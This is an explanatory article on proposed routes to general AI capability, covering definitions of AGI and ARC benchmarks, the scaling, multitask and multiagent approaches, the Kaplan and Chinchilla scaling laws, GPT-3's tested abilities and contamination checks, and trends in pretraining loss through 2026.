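# Routes to general AI capability: scaling, multitask training and multiagent training

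## What general capability means and the three proposed routes to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle most of the intellectual tasks a person can, rather than a single task such as playing chess or labeling photographs. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about the exact definition. The part of the idea that experiments can test is general capability, which means competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained on.

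There are three main proposals for producing general capability with machine learning. One is to train larger and larger language models on text. Another is to train a single system on many tasks. The third is to put many learning systems into a shared world, where each has to cope with the others.

### What counts as general

If a program plays fifty video games well after being trained on all fifty, its skill is only limited evidence of general capability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill they like at a task they have chosen. A strong human chess player is probably clever, because the player had to learn chess with abilities that are also useful for other things, but a chess program's skill isn't evidence of such abilities. In Chollet's view, widening the test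 from one game to fifty doesn't help much by itself, since developers who know the list can prepare for every game on it.

Developers can then test the program on a fifty-first game that they kept out of training. Researchers call this a held-out task, and if practice on the fifty makes the program better or faster at the new one, they call the effect transfer. How much transfer proves depends on how different the new task is from the training tasks. Chollet's scale starts with local generalisation, which covers new examples of a known task, such as new photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs, or new levels of a familiar game. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations within a wide domain such as driving. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has previously encountered.

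The program might also fail at the fifty-first game at first and then master it in ten minutes. Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of quick learning, or how efficiently a system acquires new skills given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. A system can have much skill and little ability to learn, or the reverse. A chess engine is extremely good at chess but cannot learn draughts at all, while a bright ten-year-old can learn nearly any game in an afternoon despite being mediocre at most of them.

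Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, adds the ability to act coherently over days or months. In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he suggests that these abilities might go together because a system can handle a narrow task with memorised rules of thumb, while a wide range of tasks, scarce data or a long project all require it to draw more from limited experience.

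Published definitions of AGI tend to be based on either performance or learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with scores in ten areas of cognition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests that Chollet began, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions by performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, and that definitions by learning may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

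The worry about puzzles has become pressing because AI systems are now very good at them. The current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, while people could solve all of the games. By 17 November, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

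That is quick learning by any ordinary standard, but it is within one format. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, developers had public examples to practise on, and ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a system that infers a rule well enough to answer one of the original coloured-grid ARC puzzles correctly has acquired a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks.

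### The basic terms of training

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, it might output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Training means comparing that output with the right answer, adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this a great many times.

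A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. The model produced by pretraining is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

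Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program using a score instead of correct answers. In a 2018 lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Ilya Sutskever summarized it as trying something slightly random and doing more of it if the result beats expectations. A program in a maze might get one point for reaching the exit and nothing anywhere else. If it never reaches the exit, it never learns anything, which is the persistent difficulty with RL. The maze, the task and the scoring together form an environment. Other examples of environments are a chessboard with its rules, and a folder containing a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass.

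Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the learner. Sutskever's example was an old backgammon system, which started with networks that played badly, had them play each other, and reinforced whatever won. It found strategies that the best human players had not noticed.

### The three routes

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for scaling in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He holds that over any stretch of several years AI becomes more intelligent as it moves to larger computers, and that new algorithms are largely discoveries made along the way. A further argument applies to language models. Text records people doing arithmetic, drafting contracts, gossiping and fixing software, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting text should sooner or later pick up whatever abilities help to predict it. The training signal is next-token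 loss, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities to teach. Ngo argues that once neural networks use as much computing power as a human brain, or as all human brains together, anyone who still rules out general intelligence needs a specific reason why networks should be so much less efficient than brains.

The argument for multitask training is that a network can get through one task by memorising tricks specific to it, but thousands of tasks would require so many tricks that a general method eventually becomes the simpler solution. Sutskever's lecture describes a version called meta-learning, which trains directly for quick learning. Each training case is a whole task rather than, for example, a single photograph. The network receives a few examples of the task and is scored on what it does next, so that it becomes a learning algorithm itself. The training signal is the total error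 or reward across all the tasks. Sutskever acknowledged that the method assumes new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, whereas the new task someone wants done will often lie outside it.

The multiagent route is attractive because opponents who learn keep getting harder to beat, while any fixed set of tasks eventually runs out. In an email of June 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever argued that agents (programs that act in an environment) always set one another the right level of challenge, however clever or stupid they are, so the pressure to improve has no upper limit. The rules of the game can stay simple while the best strategy becomes immensely complex. Agents learn from winning or losing against the others, or from a shared score where they cooperate. Sutskever also said in the lecture that self-play turns computing power into data, and he expected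 computing power to grow very fast. He said the biggest open question was how to get agents trained inside a game to solve tasks outside it.

In 2017, OpenAI worked on several of these routes at once. Sutskever's June email lists a bot for the video game Dota 2, "rapid learning of new games" (which he admitted was not where it should be), robotics and self-play. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes training robot controllers entirely in simulation while varying friction, delays and sensor noise, so that the controllers had to adapt to whatever physics they met. This is close to multitask training. The email has no heading for language models, but OpenAI was scaling them too, using recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Pachocki lists this work with self-play and robotics among the projects that convinced the company of the value of scaling around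 2017, and calls it the most notable in retrospect because the GPT models grew out of it.

In July 2017 Sutskever thought that computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that two to four more years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation" would produce the right algorithm. He was well placed to judge, but the GPT models came from a different project.

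Developers have since combined the routes. They pretrain a current model on text and then train it with reinforcement learning in many environments, and Pachocki describes its reasoning as increasingly blended with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Even the backgammon system combined routes, since it also benefited from scale. Sutskever pointed out that the largest of its networks played best.

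### Easy paths and hard paths

Each route assumes that its kind of training environment leads to general intelligence. In 2020 Ngo asked how common such environments are. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would produce general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and even a large set of separate tasks will usually produce narrow skills unless it has some special feature, such as agents that keep adapting to one another.

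According to Ngo, whether training in an environment produces general intelligence depends on how much better a generally intelligent system would score there than a narrow one, and on whether training can reach such a system by small steps. Training reduces the loss gradually, so it can get stuck where no small change improves the system, even if a very different system would have a much lower loss. For example, training on chess might never produce a general intelligence, even if one would be the best possible chess player.

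Ngo's main evidence came from games. People used to think that playing chess at the highest level would take general intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft were each useless for anything but their own game. Networks learn what their feedback rewards, and feedback always concerns some particular task, so developers have no principled way to reward success on tasks absent from training. This is a good argument against training on a single game as a route to general capability, but it applies less directly to training on text or on thousands of tasks at once. Ngo agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, was some evidence for easy paths.

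Ngo thinks the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without a designed environment is weak evidence that a suitable environment is easy to create. Even if only one planet in a trillion had the right conditions, any creatures asking how rare those conditions are would live on such a planet, so human existence shows only that at least one environment works. Ngo suggests imagining that other species had as many neurons as humans, without the added weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve. He expects that most would get better at their own way of life but never develop advanced mathematics.

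Convergent evolution might recover some of the lost evidence. Sutskever's lecture gives an apparent example in apes and birds, whose lineages split very long ago and whose brains have different structures. Human existence did not depend on clever birds, so they are a partly independent trial. They are not fully independent because the lucky ingredient could be something ancient that most animals share. Ngo gives sexual selection as a possible example.

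One commenter on Ngo's argument thought that the real limit was computing power. The commenter said that work on Go had not been held back by the lack of a simulator, that researchers were still struggling with the existing Atari games and had no use for hundreds more, and that OpenAI had not run GPT-3 through all of its training text even once. Ngo replied that the question was whether different environments would bring much faster progress towards AGI. He asked whether researchers with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power would know what to train on. If not, environments would become the bottleneck later. Both could be right, since the limit can change as computing power grows.

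### Three checks on the evidence

The evidence for a route is usually a system that got better at many things, and that improvement nearly always has more than one explanation.

The test tasks may not have been held out. This is hard to rule out with language models, because their pretraining text can contain the test questions and answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test sets and an independent third-party audit. Chollet argues that the tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who have seen the tasks can build in the solutions.

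More computing power could explain almost any gain, so a fair comparison between training methods must give each the same amount. If a network trained on a thousand tasks beats a network trained on one, but also trains for a hundred times as long, the variety of tasks may not have helped. Pachocki observes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, and in a 2017 email Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. If that is even roughly right, almost any training idea will look good when it is tested with more computing power.

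Another test is ablation, which means removing the supposed cause of a gain to see whether the gain disappears. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a recent example that involved no training. In July 2026 OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing one setting to keep the model's earlier reasoning available as it played and another to condense long histories. ARC Prize then saw a similar jump with GPT-6 Astra. At the same "high" level of reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning. Anyone comparing only the two models' top scores would have credited better training with much of the improvement that came from better memory. GPT-6 Astra was still much stronger, since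 even with the standard software it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

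## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Current models far outperform it, but it was the best evidence up to then that a network trained only to predict text could learn many skills that nobody had set out to teach it. In the same year, researchers found formulas for how far a language model's loss falls as the model grows. These two results turned scaling from a minority opinion into a plan whose cost could be estimated.

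### What predicting text requires

At each position in its training text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's early models. Training then makes the token that actually came next a little more likely. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the trained network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage.

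Ordinary text contains many tasks, even though this procedure doesn't specify any. If a web page reads "48 plus 76 is", the network needs arithmetic to predict what follows. If a sentence appears in French and then in English, it needs to translate. A film review that criticises the acting at length probably ends with a low score, so predicting the score takes some understanding of the reviewer's opinion. A network trained on varied text therefore practises thousands of tasks at once, each in proportion to how often it appears in the text. This is implicit multitask learning, whereas instruction tuning, a later method, trains models explicitly on collections of tasks.

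*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a May 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a language model learns as its loss falls. Branwen measures loss in bits per character, and a model that guesses at random starts at 8. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings the loss down to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4, and the model's sentences start to make sense at about 2. People achieve roughly 0.7 on the same task.

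The remaining errors are rare, so correcting them barely changes the average loss. A model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, and the gain from remembering whether a character in a story is dead is far smaller. Branwen argues that because a model has already learned the easy patterns, it can get close to human loss only by learning about things like causes and motives.

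Branwen argues that, given enough text, a network needs less room to predict sums with a general method for addition than by memorising them. Branwen accepts that networks memorise first, and that tens of thousands of memorised sums may take up no more room than the general method, but the internet contains far more sums than that.

The argument shows that a very low loss would require something like intelligence, but not that training would ever reach such a loss. Branwen had long found it unconvincing for this reason. The passages that call for logic might give too faint a signal to learn from, or a model might use all its capacity to store facts. Finding out required training large models.

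### The 2020 scaling law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Parameters are mostly just the network's weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. When neither text nor training time was the limiting factor, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

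L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of parameters N tenfold multiplies the loss L by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the trend held across six orders of magnitude in model size. Kaplan and colleagues could change the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

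The models were trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and were also tested on books and Wikipedia. Their loss on books and Wikipedia was slightly higher than on the web pages, but both losses fell in parallel as the models grew. This is modest generalisation, from one sort of English text to another.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for computing power, and worked out how a developer should divide additional computing power between model size and text. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models learn more from each token and need less text to reach a given loss. This is why the recommendation favors model size, even though the exponent for data is slightly larger, which would seem to favor adding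 text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter.

### The Chinchilla formula

Taken literally, the 2020 law lets the loss fall towards zero as models grow. That can't happen, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

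L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

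| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

These predictions are for DeepMind's mix of text, and the loss on other text would differ. At a loss of 2.00, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 13.5%. At 1.94 it is about 14.4%, and for a perfect predictor it would be only about 18%.

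According to the formula, about four fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would only have reached a loss of 1.94, which is what the formula predicts for Chinchilla, a model less than half GPT-3's size.

Chinchilla used nearly twice as much computing power as GPT-3 and about the same amount as Gopher, so Gopher is the fairer comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both Chinchilla and Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. (GPT-3 scored 43.9%.) Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. Some of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, but most of it probably came from the extra text.

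The two groups gave such different advice partly because they scheduled their training runs differently. Developers normally make the adjustments to a model's weights smaller as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, and also tested larger models. They found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size should have had around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 was trained on.

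The constants in the formula later turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the training runs when it should have added them up. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13%. Their version is:

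L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This gives a predicted loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the gap shrinks by almost half. Size also matters more under the new constants, since an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's text would reach 1.95 and beat Chinchilla. The practical advice did not change, and the new constants fit it better. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, as DeepMind's other two methods did, while the old constants implied about 70.

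### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not which skills the model will have at that loss. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested for skills directly in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. Because a larger model uses more computing power per token, the series shows the combined effect of size and computing power.

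At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on thousands of examples of each task before testing it. Brown and colleagues instead kept GPT-3's weights fixed and put any instructions and examples in the prompt. In the zero-shot tests the model got only an instruction in plain English, and in the one-shot tests it also got one worked example. In the few-shot tests it got as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token window, usually between 10 and 100.

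Larger models scored higher on most tasks, and they often benefited more from examples. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, and the last score beat the best fine-tuned systems. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% against a previous record of 68.0%. Much of that improvement depended on seeing examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which showed that the answer was a single word. The format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

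GPT-3's score for translating French to English on BLEU, the standard scale, nearly doubled from 21.2 with no examples in the prompt to 39.2 with many. It was worse at translating out of English, as might be expected when 93% of its training text was English. It answered 65.2% of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, correctly, compared with 57% for the average applicant. People trying to distinguish its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

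GPT-3's failures were just as varied. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and rephrasing the question didn't help much. It also struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On the high school part of RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school English exams, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. It also did badly on QuAC, a test built from conversations between a student and a teacher. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is poorly suited to going back and comparing two passages. They also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

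Some of the most informative tests were word puzzles that Brown and colleagues made up because the training text was unlikely to contain them. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many, which suggests that it learned the task from the prompt. No model in the series could reverse a word, perhaps because the models process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

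GPT-3's learning from a few examples is partly the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure. A few dozen examples is very little practice, but the model had already been trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition counts that training too. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks or recognising ones from its training. For translation it must have been mostly recognising, since 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from.

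### Memorised test answers

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, as did many of the tests used to evaluate it, so the two overlapped. OpenAI tried to remove the overlap before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Brown and colleagues therefore removed test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again on the rest. This flagged over half the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed. In three reading tests, for example, the training text contained the passages but, in every case the researchers inspected, not the questions and answers. The exceptions included a pronoun test called the Winograd schemas, 132 of which appeared in the training text. The researchers marked that result as doubtful and left out several other benchmarks that the training text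 contained almost entirely.

This is decent evidence that GPT-3's good scores didn't come simply from memorisation, but it isn't conclusive. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining questions might have been easier than the ones they removed, which would hide the effect of memorisation. A search for matching words also can't catch a paraphrase.

Arithmetic is a cleaner case, because a program can generate new problems at random. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions, each written in two forms, and found only 17, yet GPT-3 got 80% of the additions right. Its mistakes often came from not carrying a 1, which is more typical of working out a sum than of recalling the answer.

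### Smooth loss and sudden skills

The arithmetic results also started an argument, because accuracy jumped between the two largest models in the series while the loss did not. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time and scored less than 10% on everything harder. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and most three-digit ones. Kaplan and colleagues had expected this kind of mismatch, and compared it to an economy whose total output grows smoothly while particular inventions arrive abruptly.

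Researchers later used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that appear suddenly at a certain model size, but they disagreed about whether the suddenness was real. Sceptics attribute it to the scoring. GPT-3's arithmetic tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^4. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 6% to 24% to 66%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden grasp of addition. The GPT-3 series also had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise would look abrupt across that gap.

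On the other hand, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice, because a bookkeeper can't use a total with only three of its four digits right. Networks may also really switch methods at some point. Branwen thought they move from memorised sums to a general rule for addition once the rule predicts the text better.

The scoring explanation probably accounts for much of the jump in arithmetic. But it doesn't help much with planning, because people can only use the smoother curve to predict a skill if they already know which skill to look for and can measure partial progress on it. In 2020 nobody could do that for skills in general. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers, or who knew what a larger model would learn.

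### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

GPT-3 seemed to support a view that Branwen's essay named the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Branwen attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which size still matters a great deal but researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain.

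GPT-3 was evidence for the strong version of the scaling hypothesis. Its basic design was two years old, its training method was about as simple as possible, and it could learn from examples in a prompt even though nobody had built in that ability. Branwen, who had once been highly sceptical of the hypothesis, saw no sign that the gains from scaling were ending.

*Scaling Hypothesis* (johanneshage, 2021) used Branwen's figures to estimate that matching people at predicting text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would have cost about $10 trillion at the time. Assuming that training would keep getting more efficient, it estimated that AGI would arrive in the late 2030s. This equates AGI with human-level text prediction, which is questionable because a model might become very useful long before it reaches that level, or still lack something AGI requires after reaching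 it.

The same post reports two objections from podcast interviews. The engineer George Hotz said that the error in predicting the next character is the wrong thing to minimise if the aim is general intelligence. Chollet thought there wasn't enough text. johanneshage replied that GPT-3 had trained on less than half of its main web dataset, so plenty was left. Chinchilla later strengthened Chollet's objection, because by its rule a trillion-parameter model needs about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

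Other critics accepted that the loss would keep falling but doubted that this would make models much more capable. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would stay weak at the reasoning itself and wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 show that this was wrong as a forecast about language models in general. But the models behind those results had a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, so the results don't show how capable models trained only on prediction would have become.

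Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had similar doubts. They wrote that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, because the loss counts every token equally, whether it is a comma or the answer to a question, and because a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, feedback from people, and images. Branwen was less worried. A May 2022 follow-up, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, concluded that "the curves have not bent". That was true of the loss, but it didn't settle whether prediction was the right target.

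GPT-3 also changed minds about how carefully researchers would have to design a training environment. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, had expected AGI later than many others did, largely because the hard paths hypothesis seemed plausible. But GPT-3 was quite general even though its environment was little more than a collection of web pages and books. Shah therefore gave more weight to the possibility that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and expected AGI somewhat sooner. Ngo's views shifted in the same direction.

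Neither of them concluded that text would be enough. GPT-3 used language well but arguably couldn't reason, so Ngo suggested that perhaps language, like chess in his earlier argument, didn't require general intelligence. He considered this much weaker evidence than the chess case. He thought it quite possible that models trained on text alone would level off before they learned to reason.

One commenter blamed the network's design and expected that a better-designed one trained on the same text would become an AGI. Shah doubted that, but wouldn't rule out that a larger network with GPT-3's design would learn to reason.

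## Larger pretraining runs in 2025 and 2026

Up to GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI used around 100 times as much computing power for each numbered GPT as for the one before, but the pattern then ended. In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that until those reports, most of the industry had expected scaling to continue for the foreseeable future. Yet according to figures OpenAI published in November 2026, its pretraining was improving about seven times as fast as it had between 2022 and 2025.

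### GPT-4.5 and the claimed plateau

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a poor reception. It had probably hoped to call the model GPT-5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Also in February 2025, a commentary in Fortune argued that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, much as Moore's law, a long-running trend in computer chips, arguably began to slow a decade earlier.

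With its larger pretraining run, GPT-4.5 kept up with the earlier trend in benchmark scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Epoch AI found that the best models without special training in reasoning had gained about 6 points a year, and at that rate a model released when GPT-4.5 was should have scored about 138. GPT-4.5 looked weak because OpenAI already had a better model, o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. o1 was released two months before GPT-4.5 and scored 142.7.

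GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0, although it very likely took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, which had come to improve performance much more per dollar than pretraining. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, they could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training would match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

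OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reasoning training takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI was short of chips and under pressure from competitors. Continuing the old pattern would have meant a pretraining run of about 10^27 arithmetic operations for GPT-5, which You estimated would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months.

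Both analyses predicted in 2025 that this pause would end. Epoch AI expected spending on reasoning training to grow so fast that within about a year it would no longer be small compared with spending on pretraining, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5. Larger models followed, including Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

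### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the base models behind 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Pachocki published the figures for political as well as scientific reasons. He wants developers to agree on common safety limits that depend partly on loss.

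He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor. They are equivalent because a compressor can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Ideally, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports figures from Pachocki's post. The table converts them into bits and into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

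| Base model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 1.0 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. With so few points, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range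 of about four to ten.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes from the chart that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a base model hardly better than GPT-4's, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. Pretraining began to improve with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI thus took 14 months to match the pretraining of a model that people had called a disappointment, and part of the steep fall in early 2026 was only a return to a level it had already reached.

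The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the bend is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but he raises another concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a model predicts a word in two pieces, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Its average loss is 0.46 per token. If a new tokenizer treats the word as one token, an equally good model gives it a probability of 0.4, and the loss is 0.92. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024. If it did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress and made the early part of the curve too flat, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years later.

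### How much one company's code can show

Testing on private code has the advantage that a model can't have memorised it from the web, but code is a very narrow sample of human knowledge. A developer that adds more code to its training text will get a lower loss on code even if the model learns nothing more about medicine or contract law. Ord also made this criticism, because recent models train more heavily on code.

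In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took the base models of 19 openly available reasoning models and measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so a base model that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too.

That correlation comes from comparing models of very different quality, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A company's choice of training text can still make its models better at some subjects than others. The startup Magic, which wants to automate AI research, gives an unusually detailed example in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It estimated that the recipe behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, would need 127 times as much computing power to match Magic's own recipe on worked solutions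 to mathematics problems, 120 times as much on computer science papers, 48 times on private code and 21 times on mathematics papers. Magic's recipe had no such advantage on local news and law.

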